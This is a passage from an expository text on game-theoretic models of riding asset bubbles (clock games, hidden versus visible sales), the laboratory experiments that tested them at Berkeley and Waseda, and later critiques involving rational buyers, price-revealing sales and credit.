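With a window of 50 periods and everything else the same, the wait falls to 4.8 periods. That is about a fifth of the previous wait, although the window is still a little over half as long as before. The shorter window raises the hazard rate to 4.5 percent because the six messages arrive closer together, which makes it more likely that someone else is about to sell. At that hazard rate, a trader will accept a much smaller loss before she sells.

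Brunnermeier and Morgan use undercutting to explain why players wait longer when their signals are spread over a wider window. In a wider window, each player knows less about when the others got their signals, so it is harder for her to sell just before whoever was going to take the last slot. The gain from waiting is 2 percent a period regardless of the window's width.

More slots also lengthen the wait, and more players shorten it. In terms of the auction, a bidder can afford to ask for more when there are plenty of winning places, and must ask for less when more bidders compete for them. Changing one number at a time from the basic case gives these results:

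| Players | Slots | Window | Hazard rate when each sells | Average share of the price lost by being too late | Wait after the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 90 periods | 2.7% | 74% | 22.9 periods |
| 6 | 3 | 50 periods | 4.5% | 45% | 4.8 periods |
| 6 | 2 | 90 periods | 3.7% | 54% | 8.5 periods |
| 6 | 4 | 90 periods | 2.2% | 92% | 63.9 periods |
| 8 | 3 | 90 periods | 3.4% | 59% | 10.6 periods |

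Going from two slots to four makes the waiting time more than seven times as long, because the hazard rate gets close to 2 percent. At that level, even the risk of losing the whole price would not make a trader sell. With five slots for six traders, the hazard rate is about 1.9 percent and the formula has no solution, so only the forced end of the round could make anyone sell. The same happens with three slots if the window is longer than about 132 periods.

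In the bubble model, the critical mass κ and the window η affect the traders' decision only through their product. A critical mass of one third with a window of 90 periods leads to the same crash as a critical mass of one half with a window of 60, and in both cases each trader waits 6.5 periods. In a small group this is only approximately true. Six traders with two slots and a window of 90 wait 8.5 periods, while six traders with three slots and a window of 60 wait 7.5. The product is the same, but a trader with the longer window knows less about when the second of her rivals will sell than a trader with the shorter window knows about the third.

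### From six players to very many

Adding players without adding slots makes slots scarcer, so isolating the effect of the number of players requires adding slots in proportion. Here the number of slots is always half the number of players, and the window is 90 periods.

| Players | Slots | Wait after the signal | Average age of the bubble when the round ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 27.8 periods | 57.8 periods |
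| 6 | 3 | 22.9 periods | 61.5 periods |
| 12 | 6 | 21.3 periods | 62.9 periods |
| 100 | 50 | 19.7 periods | 64.3 periods |
| Without limit | Half | 19.5 periods | 64.5 periods |

The last row is the worked example of the bubble model, with a wait of 19.5 periods and a crash at age 64.5. As the number of players grows, Φ(K, I, x) approaches e^(κx), and the formula becomes the one for the bubble model. Brunnermeier and Morgan prove in their 2006 draft that any finite group waits longer than the wait in this limit.

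Φ is the average of an exponential function of the fraction of the window that has passed when the critical mass completes. With very many traders, that fraction is always κ. With six, it varies, although its average is still one half. The exponential function curves upward, so its average over a spread of values is higher than its value at the average. A is therefore 1.591 instead of the bubble model's 1.568, and B is 0.647 instead of 0.638. The larger A lowers the hazard rate and the larger B raises the numerator in the formula, and both changes make the wait longer.

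In their slides for the paper, Brunnermeier and Morgan show this more directly by comparing large and small groups at the point where the critical mass completes. With thousands of traders, another is certain to sell an instant later, and the price crashes before anyone who hesitated can sell. With six traders and a window of 90 periods, the messages are about 13 periods apart on average, so a trader who waits one more period after two others have sold will usually still find the last slot open.

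The table shows that the bubble is shorter with fewer players, even though each player waits longer. On average, three out of six players have heard after three sevenths of the window, while half of a very large group takes half the window. This difference outweighs the extra waiting.

Real markets may be somewhere in between, with many small traders who get their news from a few sources. In the 2006 draft, Brunnermeier and Morgan give the example of a market where some investors rely on *The Wall Street Journal* and others on a television business programme. The draft therefore includes a version with very many traders in a few groups. Everyone in a group hears the news at the same time, and the round ends when K groups have sold.

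This version has many equilibria. With six groups, three slots and a window of 90 periods, any common waiting time from 8.5 to 22.9 periods is an equilibrium. Suppose everyone waits 15 periods. Just before her group sells, a trader is in danger only if three of the other five groups sell. Waiting costs her 1.9 percent a period, less than the 2 percent she gains. Once her group has sold, sales by two other groups are enough to end the round, and waiting costs her 2.2 percent a period, more than she gains. She therefore does best to sell when her group does, and the same argument holds for any other waiting time in that range.

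The longest of these waits is the same as for six individual traders, and Brunnermeier and Morgan show that it is also the best equilibrium for the traders. But they need not settle on it, and the shortest wait is less than half of the 19.5 periods that traders would wait if no two of them heard the news at the same time. A few shared sources of news can therefore make a bubble longer or shorter, depending on how long the traders expect each other to wait. As the number of groups grows, the range of waits narrows to 19.5 periods.

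## What happens once a move can be seen?

In the games described so far, no trader sees another sell. That suits a large market, but a company can hardly launch a music player or an AI model in secret. Brunnermeier and Morgan therefore also solve a version of the six-trader game in which every trader learns of each sale an instant after it happens. The traders still wait after getting their messages, but once one of them sells, the other five all try to sell at once, including any who have not yet had a message.

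### Why the first sale starts a rush

Suppose the first sale comes at period 150, when the price is 20.1, and the true value is 13.5 because it stopped growing at period 130. In equilibrium nobody sells before receiving a message, so the other five traders can infer from the sale that the price has passed the true value. Some of them already knew this but did not know whether the others did, and the sale makes it common knowledge. Brunnermeier and Morgan compare this to the puzzle of the muddy children, where the father's announcement has the same effect as the first sale. The sale is also easier to believe than an announcement by a trader would be, because selling before receiving a message is a losing move.

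Two slots are left for five traders. If all five sell immediately, each has a two-in-five chance of getting 20.1 and otherwise gets 13.5, an average of 16.1. A trader who holds back while the others sell gets 13.5 for certain. They would all do better to wait ten periods and then sell together, when the price would be 24.5 and the average 17.9. But a trader who sold one period before the others would be sure of 24.0, so this plan unravels as a bubble with a known end date does. This round also has a known end date, because it cannot last more than 200 periods after the ripe moment and everyone now knows that moment has passed.

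Brunnermeier and Morgan call this Bertrand competition, after the theory in which two shops selling the same product undercut each other's prices until neither makes a profit. Here, each trader tries to sell before the others, so they all sell immediately.

Mistakes therefore upset the game more easily when sales are visible. Suppose each of the six traders has a 2 percent chance of selling by accident before the ripe moment. At least one of them does so in about 11 percent of rounds, and when sales are visible, one accident is enough to set off the rush. When sales are hidden, it takes three accidents to end the round early, which happens about once in 6,500 rounds.

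### How long the first trader waits

If all six traders wait equally long after hearing, a trader who reaches the end of her wait and sees that no one has sold knows she was the first to hear, because anyone who heard earlier would already have sold. When sales are hidden, she can conclude only that at most two others heard before her.

She still does not know whether someone else heard just after her and is about to sell. If that happens, she joins the rush and misses out with a probability of three in five. Writing h1 for the chance that one of the others sells in the next instant, the condition at the moment of selling is

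h1 × (I − K)/(I − 1) × (average share of the price lost) = g.

With a window of 90 periods, h1 is 6.8 percent per period, compared with 2.7 percent in the hidden game, because the danger here comes from the first sale rather than only from the third. But she also loses less if she misses out, 49 percent of the price on average compared with 74 percent in the hidden game, because nobody heard before her and so the ripe moment was probably recent. Multiplying 6.8 percent by three fifths and by 49 percent gives the 2 percent that she gains by waiting one more period.

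The solution has the same form as the formula for the hidden game. Let G = g(I − 1)/(I − K), A1 = Φ(1, I, ηλ) and B1 = Φ(1, I, η(λ − g)), where Φ is again the Kummer function. Then

τ1 = (1/g) log[ λB1 / (G − (G − λ)A1) ].

Here G is 3.33 percent, A1 is 1.172 and B1 is 0.867, so the wait is 18.5 periods.

Brunnermeier and Morgan's 2008 working paper is inconsistent about G. Its derivation leads to the value used here, but the formula in its final proposition has gI/(I − K + 1) instead, which is 3 percent. That gives a wait of 13.9 periods, the basis for their prediction of 14 periods in the experiment. The 2006 draft has the same mismatch. The payoffs support the derivation, because a trader caught in the rush is one of five competing for two slots. The other expression would fit six traders competing for two.

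### Longer or shorter than before?

The table compares the two versions for six traders and three slots, using the value of G from the derivation.

| Window | Wait when sales are hidden | Wait when sales are visible | Average age of the bubble at the end, hidden | Average age of the bubble at the end, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 periods | 4.8 periods | 7.7 periods | 26.3 periods | 14.8 periods |
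| 90 periods | 22.9 periods | 18.5 periods | 61.5 periods | 31.3 periods |
| 120 periods | 73.1 periods | 31.8 periods | 124.5 periods | 48.9 periods |

With a narrow window, traders wait longer when they can see each other sell. The messages arrive close together, so a rival may sell at any moment in either version. A trader who is slow loses her slot in the hidden game, but in the visible game she still has two chances in five of getting one. With a wide window, traders wait longer when sales are hidden. The chance of a third hidden sale falls toward 2 percent, the level at which nobody would want to sell, so the wait grows very long. The chance of a first sale in the visible game stays well above that level. The two waits are equal at a window of about 76 periods, or about 60 in Brunnermeier and Morgan, who use the other value of G. On either figure, whether visibility lengthens or shortens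 the wait depends on the width of the window.

In every row of the table, though, the bubble ends much sooner when sales are visible, because the round is over as soon as the first trader to hear has finished waiting. Traders as a group therefore earn less. With a window of 90 periods, they average about 1.5 times the true value, compared with 1.9 times when sales are hidden.

When moves are visible, the wait shrinks quickly as the group grows, from 8.5 periods with 12 traders and six slots to less than one period with 100 traders and 50 slots. In the hidden game, the same two groups wait 21.3 and 19.7 periods. With 100 traders, the second message follows the first after less than a period on average, so the first trader to hear cannot wait long without being beaten, and she still gains only 2 percent for each period she waits. With very many traders, the wait disappears and the bubble ends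 almost as soon as it begins.

Abreu and Brunnermeier's bubble therefore depends on the traders' sales being hidden. In their 2006 draft, Brunnermeier and Morgan point out that waiting vanishes in the bubble model once sales are visible. They call this implication perverse and attribute it to the assumption of countless tiny traders. When there are few players, or each has a large share of the information, they wait whether or not moves are visible. In most real situations moves are partly visible, and Brunnermeier and Morgan expect them to bunch together more closely the easier they are to see.

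### News that contains no information

Traders who cannot see each other's sales may still all see something else, so Abreu and Brunnermeier add synchronizing events to the bubble model. These events arrive at random, so nobody can sell ahead of them, and they contain no information about the asset. Abreu and Brunnermeier assume that only traders who have known for some minimum time that the price is too high notice the events. They reason that professionals grow warier the longer they have known, and so watch more carefully for anything that might end the bubble.

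This version has many equilibria. In one, everybody ignores the events, and the bubble lasts as long as it did without them. Abreu and Brunnermeier concentrate on the opposite case, in which everyone who notices an event sells, because it is the hardest one for a bubble to survive. They prove that only one equilibrium of this kind exists. If enough traders have known about the bubble for long enough when an event occurs, their combined sales burst it, so trivial news can cause a crash.

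The attack fails if too few traders are ready. Suppose the critical mass is one half and the window is 90 periods, as in the worked example. Traders sell 19 periods after they hear if nothing happens, but they sell at an event if they have known for at least five periods. If an event occurs at period 200, everyone who heard by period 195 sells. If the price holds, fewer than half of the traders had heard by period 195, so the ripe moment must have come after period 150.

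After the attack fails, the traders who have just sold buy back, and so do those who had sold before the event. The next to sell will be the trader who heard just after period 195 and so took no part in the attack. Her 19 periods are up at period 214. Unless another event occurs, nobody will sell before then, so for those 14 periods traders can profit from the rising price without fear of a crash.

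A failed attack strengthens the bubble only temporarily. If the ripe moment was period 160, a critical mass of traders has received the signal by period 205 and finishes waiting at period 224, so the bubble bursts by then with or without an earlier failed attack.

Traders could respond to many kinds of events, from economic statistics to the weather, but a trader gains nothing by reacting to one that the others ignore. Abreu and Brunnermeier see this as a second synchronization problem, in addition to the first. They suggest that it could explain fashions in financial news. For example, trade figures moved the American stock market in the 1980s, but in the late 1990s traders ignored them and reacted to the statements of Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve.

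### When the price drops

Traders are most likely to notice a sudden fall in the price. In another version of the model, the behavioural traders occasionally lose confidence and will hold the shares only at a lower price. If the professionals do not burst the bubble then, the behavioural traders regain confidence and the price returns to its old path.

Selling after a drop loses money if the bubble survives. Suppose the price falls from 100 to 90, and a crash would take it to 30. A trader who sells at 90 loses 10 if the price recovers to 100 and she buys back in, but saves 60 if the bubble bursts. Ignoring the risk that too many traders sell at once, she should sell only if she thinks the chance of a crash is above one in seven.

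The traders who have known longest think a crash most likely, so they are the ones who sell. If they make up a critical mass, the drop turns into a crash, which Abreu and Brunnermeier call a price cascade. If not, the market rebounds. Everyone can then infer that the bubble is younger than the sellers feared, and those who sold at 90 buy back at 100 an instant later. If a second drop follows soon after, fewer traders will sell, because they have just learned that too few others were ready to sell.

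Abreu and Brunnermeier assume that price drops come from random changes in the mood of behavioural traders, so their model explains only how professionals respond to a drop.

### How a rush differs from an information cascade

People also move one after another when they copy each other. Suppose a town has two restaurants, A and B, and each visitor has a private tip about which is better, with a two-thirds chance of being right. The first two visitors follow their tips to A. The third has a tip for B, but she sees two people in A and guesses that both had tips for A, which outweigh her own, so she goes to A. The fourth learns nothing from her choice, since she would have gone to A whatever her tip was, so he goes to A too, as does everyone after him. There is a one in nine chance that the first two tips were both wrong and everyone goes to the worse restaurant. Economists call this an information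 cascade.

An information cascade requires people to choose in turn, seeing earlier choices but not the private information behind them. Each person's private information must also be weak enough for a few earlier choices to outweigh it. The visitors do not compete, and the third would go to A even if it had unlimited tables. A rush for slots, by contrast, requires scarcity. The remaining players must see the move and know that there isn't room for everyone and that moving now is better than being left behind. They do not need to learn anything about the asset. Even a trader who knew its true value would join the rush, because she would otherwise lose her chance of a slot.

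The visible clock game contains some of each. A trader who has not yet had a message learns from the first sale that the price is too high, much as the third visitor learns something about restaurant A. This alone would not make her sell at once, because if there were slots for all five remaining traders, she could wait while the price kept rising.

One move can prompt another in a third way. *The Effect of Endogenous Timing on Coordination Under Asymmetric Information* (Brindisi and Hyndman, 2011) studies two players who each gain from investing if the other does too. When one invests early, she reveals what she knows and removes the other's worry about investing alone. In the paper's experiments, the information affected people's behaviour more than the reassurance did. Neither effect involves scarcity, since the second player is glad that the first has invested.

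### Leaving in waves without private signals

Seeing one player leave can also lead others to stay. *Exit game with private information* (2022) models a war of attrition between two players who share a market. Each knows privately how long he is prepared to hold out, and each can see whether the other has left. In one simulated round, the first player gives up early and the second never leaves, because he now has a monopoly.

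Recent theory also covers the reverse case, in which each departure makes staying less attractive. Abbring and Yu (2026), in *Interdependent Hitting Times*, use the example of two large stores that draw customers to a declining shopping mall. Each earns less once the other has closed, and both can see how bad conditions are. Suppose conditions are rated on a scale where higher numbers are worse. Store A would close at 5 if B were still open, but at 3 if it were alone. Store B would close at 6 if A were still open, but at 4 if it were alone. When conditions reach 5, A closes, and B closes too because conditions are already past its limit for staying alone. If B could survive alone until 5.5, A would close at 5 and B some time later.

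In *Collective Progress*, Cetemen, Urgun and Yariv (2023) find similar waves in teams that search for discoveries together. Members who differ may stop searching at the same moment, and the order in which members stop is predictable, but the timing is not.

These waves can happen without private messages or scarce slots. Store B closes because it has lost the customers that A attracted, and it would close even if it had known everything about A from the start. Adding private information makes such models harder to solve. Abbring and Yu discuss Áureo de Paula's 2009 model of desertion from the Union Army in the American Civil War, in which each soldier privately observes his own circumstances. They argue that its equilibrium leaves out the soldiers' fear that their comrades will desert, and they avoid the difficulty by assuming that all players have the same information.

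Abbring and Yu also warn that exits close together in time may not have influenced each other. Two stores may close in the same month because a mass layoff has hurt both, or because malls tend to attract stores of similar strength. The same caution applies to AI releases that follow one another. Abbring and Yu propose separating these explanations by comparing many malls, using the closing dates and characteristics of their stores.

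## How do people play clock games in the laboratory?

The predicted waiting times for small groups are exact enough to test on people. Brunnermeier and Morgan tested them at the University of California, Berkeley, in the spring and autumn of 2003, with 192 undergraduates playing the game with six traders and three slots. The students held on after learning that the price was too high, and they held on longer when the messages were spread over a wider window. But with the wider window, those who sold usually did so well before the predicted time, and some students sold before they had received any message.

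### Sixteen sessions at Berkeley

Each of the 16 sessions had twelve students. Before each round, a computer split them at random into two markets of six, so nobody could form a tacit agreement with the same rivals. Sessions lasted 45 rounds, except for one that network trouble cut to 35. When a student's message arrived, the price on her screen changed from red to green, and she saw the lowest and highest values the asset could have. After each round she saw the true value and what the others in her market had earned. Students received a dollar for every 50 units of the experiment's currency, an average of $15.16 each, or about 34 cents a round.

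Sales were hidden in twelve sessions, six with an awareness window of 90 periods and six with a window of 50. In the other four sessions, the window was 90 periods and a line on the screen reported each sale and its price.

In pilot sessions, students worked out who was selling by listening for each other's mouse clicks. To hide the sales, Brunnermeier and Morgan had students sell by moving the pointer into a box on the screen without clicking, but this caused accidental sales when a pointer strayed into the box. They treated sales in the first ten periods of a round as accidents and discarded them. When sales were visible, they discarded the whole round if the first sale came that early. They analysed only the last 25 rounds of each session, leaving out the first 20 because students were still learning and their choices varied a lot.

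### Predictions and results

The table compares the averages for those 25 rounds with the predictions. The predicted waits come from the formulas for small groups. With hidden sales, the predicted gap is a seventh of the window, which is the average time between consecutive messages. With visible sales, it is one period, the time the others need to react.

| In periods (predicted / observed) | Window 90, sales hidden | Window 50, sales hidden | Window 90, sales visible |
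|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the bubble at the end | 62 / 43.3 | 26 / 26.5 | 28 / 32.3 |
| Wait of the first seller | 23 / 7.0 | 5 / 4.0 | 14 / 6.6 |
| Wait of the second seller | 23 / 10.1 | 5 / 5.3 | – |
| Wait of the third seller | 23 / 12.3 | 5 / 6.7 | – |
| Gap between first and second sale | 13 / 23.5 | 7 / 18.6 | 1 / 4.2 |
| Gap between second and third sale | 13 / 15.5 | 7 / 8.7 | 1 / 1.9 |

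Brunnermeier and Morgan test the differences by counting each session as a single observation, which is cautious because students who play together for an hour influence each other. The clearest result is that the average bubble lasted longer in every one of the six sessions with the wide window than in any of the six with the narrow one, which gives the highest possible score on their rank test. The first, second and third sellers also each waited longer with the wide window, and all three differences are significant at the 5 percent level.

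Sellers sold much closer together in time when sales were visible, as predicted. The second sale came 4.2 periods after the first, compared with 23.5 when sales were hidden, and the third came 1.9 periods after the second, compared with 15.5. Here too, every session with visible sales had smaller gaps than every comparable session with hidden ones. The bubble also ended sooner when sales were visible, a difference significant at the 5 percent level.

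Brunnermeier and Morgan predicted that the first seller would wait 14 periods when sales were visible and 23 when they were hidden. First sellers actually waited 6.6 and 7.0 periods, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The failure to find the predicted difference is less serious than it looks, because the derivation gives 18.5 periods for the visible game. This roughly halves the predicted difference and makes it hard to detect with ten sessions.

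### Waits that nobody sees

The observed waits in the table are too short because a student's wait is recorded only if she sells before the round ends, which leaves out many of the students who meant to wait longest. Suppose two students hear at the same moment, one planning to wait 10 periods and the other 30, and the round ends 20 periods later. The data then contain only the 10-period wait, although the average planned wait was 20. Statisticians call the missing wait censored. First sellers are especially unrepresentative of the group, since impatient students are more likely to sell first.

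Brunnermeier and Morgan correct for this with a Tobit model, which assumes that planned waits follow a bell curve around a common average. If the round ended when a student had already waited 20 periods, the model treats her planned wait as at least 20. The corrected average wait is 17.3 periods with the wide window and 11.0 with the narrow one.

The students waited about a quarter less than the predicted 23 periods when the window was wide, and more than twice the predicted 5 when it was narrow. They waited only a little over 50% longer when the messages were spread over the wider window, whereas the theory predicts a wait almost five times as long.

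These estimates are less secure than the comparisons between sessions. Brunnermeier and Morgan warn that Tobit results are sensitive to the assumed pattern of errors. They report that the two corrected waits differ at the 1 percent level, but the printed standard errors, 5.3 and 7.5 periods, are too large for a difference of 6.3 periods to be significant. Those figures may measure something else, such as how much individual waits vary.

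### Selling before the message

Contrary to the theory, three students had already sold by the ripe moment in more than 10 percent of rounds with the 90-period window, so no bubble formed in those rounds. With the narrow window, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of rounds.

Stray mouse pointers can hardly explain so many early endings. If early sales were independent accidents, each student would need about a one in five chance of selling early by accident in every round. The gaps in the table also suggest that early selling was common. When the window was 90 periods, subtracting the two average gaps from the bubble's average age puts the first hidden sale only about 4 periods after the ripe moment, but the first message should arrive about 13 periods after it.

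Brunnermeier and Morgan find that students were more likely to sell early when the ripe moment came late in the round. Among first sellers in the wide-window version with hidden sales, the chance of selling before the message rose by about 7 percentage points for every ten periods that the ripe moment was delayed. They attribute this to some students selling once the price reached a target they had in mind.

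Students who held on until their message arrived also sold sooner after receiving it when it came late. When the ripe moment came ten periods later, the first seller in the wide-window version waited 0.7 periods less and the third seller 1.3 less. The effect was only about a third as strong with the narrow window.

In theory, the date matters only when a message arrives within the first awareness window, because a student then has some reason to wait longer. About a third of messages arrive that early with the wide window, and about a fifth with the narrow one. That could be part of the reason the effect is weaker with the narrow window. Brunnermeier and Morgan fit a single straight line to all ripe moments, which cannot separate this reason from impatience.

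The strategies students described afterwards suggest another possibility. Most said they waited for the price to rise by a certain amount after the message and then sold. If they meant a percentage, this is the equilibrium plan, because the price always grows at the same rate. But a student who waits for a rise of 5 units will wait about 20 periods if she gets the message when the price is 10, and only about 11 if she gets it when the price is 20.

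### An equilibrium that allows for mistakes

Brunnermeier and Morgan suggest repairing the theory with a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always the best, and take each other's errors into account. They leave the calculation to future work because the game is already complicated when nobody makes mistakes.

When sales are visible, a student may know that others sometimes sell by accident or because they have reached a target. She then can't be sure that a sale at period 40 was prompted by a signal, and if the true value is still growing, she loses by selling too. This could explain why the second sale came 4.2 periods after the first instead of one. Slow reflexes probably don't explain the delay, since people react to a light in about a fifth of a second and each period lasted half a second.

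In the hidden game, early sales by some students use up slots, so the others have reason to sell sooner too. Errors of a few periods also lose students little money. If everyone waits 17 periods with the wide window, a trader who then stays one more period gains 2 percent, against an expected loss from a crash of about 1.9 percent. On a price of 20 units, the difference was worth less than a twentieth of a cent to a student. With the narrow window, a group that waits 11 periods is waiting too long, but staying one more period costs each trader only about 0.3 percent of the price. Because students had so little to gain from correcting their waits, they could easily settle on a rule of thumb some distance from the equilibrium.

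### Deciding live and deciding in advance

In theory, traders who cannot see each other's sales should wait equally long whether they decide live or fix a selling time in advance. Kang and Camerer (2018) tested this in *Measured Anxiety Affects Choices in Experimental "Clock" Games*. Their game also had six traders and ended at the third sale, and John Morgan gave them the data and software from the Berkeley experiment. In one version, subjects watched the price climb and decided live when to sell. In the other, they chose a selling time in advance. The payoffs were the same in both.

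Subjects sold sooner in the live version than when they committed in advance. Kang and Camerer also measured skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating and is a sign of anxiety. Shorter waits went with higher anxiety on this measure, but a person may become anxious because she has decided to sell. The difference between live and committed play is stronger evidence that anxiety leads to earlier selling, because the payoffs were the same and only the way of deciding changed.

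In an earlier version of the study, *Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments*, two groups of subjects waited less time than the theory predicted, but their waits moved towards the prediction as they played more rounds. The paper explains this with a model in which players learn from experience and their anxiety grows from the moment they get the message. The model can also reproduce shorter waits when the message comes late and quicker selling in live play.

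Cox and James, in *Clocks and Trees*, found that people play the same timing game differently depending on whether they face a clock or a series of separate decisions. In the centipede game, people who take turns often let the pot grow, but the game unravels as predicted when they face a clock. In Dutch auctions, the price usually falls on a clock until someone accepts it. When Cox and James ran the auctions as a series of separate decisions instead, bids came close to those predicted for bidders who do not mind risk.

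### When everyone hears at once

If a bubble lasts because messages are staggered, telling everyone at the same moment should remove it. Asako, Funaki and colleagues (2017), in *(A)symmetric Information Bubbles*, tested this with 210 undergraduates at Waseda University in Japan, in seven sessions of 30. Students played in groups of five with three slots, and all sales were hidden. The price rose by 5 percent each period, and each period there was a 5 percent chance that the true value would stop growing.

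In the staggered version, three of the five students got their message at the ripe moment and the other two got it five periods later, or two periods later in one session. Students knew these rules but not which group they were in. In the public version, all five got the message at the ripe moment and saw the true value.

The predictions come from a version of the bubble model in which messages arrive on only two dates. If the dates are five periods apart and everyone waits 10 periods after their message to sell, a trader has roughly a three in five chance of being early and getting the high price. Otherwise she gets the true value, which was the price five periods before her message. Waiting the full 10 periods brings her on average 1.29 times the price at her message, and selling five periods earlier would bring about 1.28 times that price, so she waits. If everyone waits 13 periods, waiting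 brings 1.44 times the price and selling five periods earlier brings 1.48, so she does better to sell early. Asako and colleagues put the longest wait at which no trader gains by selling earlier at about 12 periods with the five-period delay and about 4 with the two-period delay.

With a public message, the longest wait is two periods. If all five plan to sell three periods after the message, they compete for three slots and each gets 1.09 times the true value on average. Any one of them would do better to sell a period earlier, for a sure 1.10. Some wait is possible because prices in the laboratory move in steps.

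At first, students waited far longer than that. The table gives the average waits, corrected for censoring in much the same way as at Berkeley. The data for the later rounds come from the two sessions that continued after round 14.

| Version | Longest predicted wait | Average wait, first 14 rounds | Average wait, later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages five periods apart | About 12 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
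| Messages two periods apart | About 4 | 5.6 | – |
| Public message | 2 | 7.1 | 2.6 |

In the first 14 rounds, students held on for longer after a public message than after a staggered one, the opposite of the prediction. They held on for about ten periods after a public message at the start, but learned to hold on for only one or two by about the 25th round. Asako and colleagues find no such trend with the five-period delay, and in the later rounds students held on for longer after a staggered message than after a public one, as predicted.

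After a public message, the students know the true value but not what the others will do. If all five wait ten periods and then sell together, each gets about 1.38 times the true value on average, even though two of them miss the high price. But each is tempted to sell a little earlier, which undermines this plan, and students seem to have needed practice to see this. Asako and colleagues compare their result with the trading experiments that Smith, Suchanek and Williams began in 1988. In those experiments all traders have the same information, but bubbles still form, and they tend to disappear as traders gain experience.

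In an earlier draft, *Symmetric Information Bubbles*, Asako, Funaki and colleagues (2017) suggested that shared information might encourage cooperation. The draft also includes a public version with groups of ten, in which students waited 4.9 periods on average in the first 14 rounds, compared with 7.1 in groups of five. This would fit the idea that larger groups find it harder to keep waiting together, but the evidence comes from only one session's worth of students.

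The width of the awareness window had no clear effect at Waseda. Students waited 6.0 periods when the messages were five periods apart and 5.6 when they were two periods apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The theory allows any wait up to a maximum, and the students' wait was within that maximum in the first case but exceeded it in the second. The Berkeley comparison is the better test because it had six sessions with a window of 90 periods and six with a window of 50, while only one session at Waseda had the two-period delay.

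The comparison in the later rounds is also weak evidence, because only one session of each kind continued. Asako and colleagues report that the difference is significant, but they count each student's choice in each round as a separate observation. If the 30 people in one session happened to be more cautious, or copied each other's habits, the test would not account for it. The fall in waits after a public message is more convincing, because it appears in both the first 14 rounds and the later ones.

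Some of the Berkeley findings did recur. In the first 14 rounds, students waited about 1.5 periods less when the ripe moment came ten periods later. Students who sold in time in one round tended to wait longer in the next, by about 0.7 periods in the public version and in the version with messages five periods apart. Neither intelligence nor attitude to risk had a consistent effect. One student told the experimenters that he had inferred the ripe moment from the sound of mouse clicks, which fell out of step when some players got the message and stopped to think. Later sessions used silent mice.

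### Students in place of traders

The students at Berkeley and Waseda knew far more about their game than a trader knows about a market. They knew the growth rate, the number of slots, the width of the awareness window and the chance that the true value would stop growing. Their messages were always correct. A professional who suspects that a share is overpriced can be wrong, and she doesn't know how long others will take to notice.

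A computer raised the price in these experiments, much as the bubble model assumes that behavioural traders will buy. The experiments can show how long people delay selling into a rising price, but not whether anyone would keep the price rising. The students also could not sell part of their holding, buy back in or bet on a fall.

Brunnermeier and Morgan acknowledge that presenting the game as a market may have influenced the results. They accepted this because a familiar story helped students learn the game, and they were mainly interested in how behaviour changed between versions. Even if students are too cautious in every version, comparing versions can still correctly show that a wider window lengthens the wait. The exact length of the wait is harder to generalize to people who manage large sums and must answer to clients.

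It is also unclear how much practice a student should have to resemble a professional. Asako and colleagues point out that professionals trade much more than students do but may have little experience of bubbles, which are rare. In their staggered version, behaviour differed modestly between early and later rounds, with students waiting 6.0 periods in the first 14 rounds and 4.2 in the later ones. The difference was much larger after a public message, when beginners held on for about ten periods and practised students for one or two.

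## Does the explanation hold in real markets?

Like the student experiments, the bubble model simplifies real markets, and critics reject three of its assumptions. The model assumes that irrational traders hold up the price, that sales don't show up in the price until the crash, and that the price rises at a fixed rate regardless of what traders do. Later theorists have dropped each of these assumptions. Informed traders still ride bubbles in their models, though sometimes for reasons unrelated to staggered signals.

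### Rational buyers

In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, behavioural traders keep buying until the critical mass has sold. This comes close to assuming the bubble that the model is meant to explain, because a price can easily stay too high if some traders are always willing to overpay.

Doblas-Madrid (2012), in *A Robust Model of Bubbles With Multidimensional Uncertainty*, builds a version in which every investor is rational. Investors still learn one after another that the true value has stopped growing, but now in each period some of them suddenly need cash and sell at any price.

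*Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), a review published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, explains why these forced sellers keep buyers in the market. Someone who knows her share is overpriced will keep it if she may find a buyer who does not know yet. That buyer knows she may be unloading it on him, but he still buys because the seller might instead be someone who urgently needs money and is selling a good share at a good price. If no one ever sold for that reason, he would refuse every offer, and the owner would have no reason to keep the share.

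In Doblas-Madrid's model, investors who sell near the peak profit at the expense of equally rational investors who kept buying or holding for a little too long. In the original model, by contrast, the professionals gain as a group at the expense of the behavioural traders.

### Sales that move the price

Abreu and Brunnermeier suspected that their results would still hold if sales moved the price, as long as random noise partly hid the effect. Doblas-Madrid develops this idea.

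*Credit-Fuelled Bubbles* (Doblas-Madrid and Lansing, 2014) uses a similar market. Investors put the shares they want to sell in one bin and the cash they want to spend in another before they know the price. The price is the cash in one bin divided by the number of shares in the other.

Suppose investors bring 1,000 in cash and forced sellers bring between 90 and 110 shares, with each whole number equally likely. The price is then between 9.09 and 11.11. If informed traders sell 5 more shares, someone watching the price can be sure of it only when the price falls below 9.09, because forced sellers alone cannot push it that low. That requires forced sales of at least 106 shares, which happens about one time in four. If forced sales vary between 80 and 120 shares, the same 5 extra shares can be detected only about one time in eight.

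When the price does reveal informed selling, everyone learns that the true value has stopped growing, and the price collapses. The amount of selling that noise can hide therefore replaces the critical mass κ, and it varies randomly from period to period. Doblas-Madrid finds that riding the bubble pays if it grows fast enough and the chance of selling before the crash is high enough, and that more noise raises this chance. The basic trade-off therefore still holds, but Doblas-Madrid and Lansing show only that equilibria with bubble riding exist, not that the equilibrium is unique.

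### A price that traders drive up themselves

Abreu and Brunnermeier assume that the price rises at the rate g until the crash, without explaining why. In Doblas-Madrid's model, the price depends on how much cash investors bring, and it rises because their incomes grow. That model does not explain the income growth, and Doblas-Madrid and Lansing use credit to explain how investors' cash can grow.

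In this model, investors can borrow up to a fixed fraction of the value of their shares. With a limit of 80 percent, an investor can borrow 80 against a share worth 100. If the price rises to 120, the investor can borrow 96 and spend the extra 16 on more shares, which pushes the price up again. After some periods, the price grows at a constant rate, much as Abreu and Brunnermeier assume. Looser lending makes the price grow faster and the bubble last longer, while higher interest rates and tighter borrowing limits can shorten or prevent a bubble.

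The sell-out condition illustrates how strong this effect could be. In the worked example of the bubble model, if the price grew 1.5 percentage points per period faster than the interest rate instead of 2, each trader would wait 7.3 periods instead of 19.5.

The credit explanation fits housing booms better than the technology boom of the late 1990s, when, according to *Why Bubbles Occur*, investors did not borrow much to buy technology shares.

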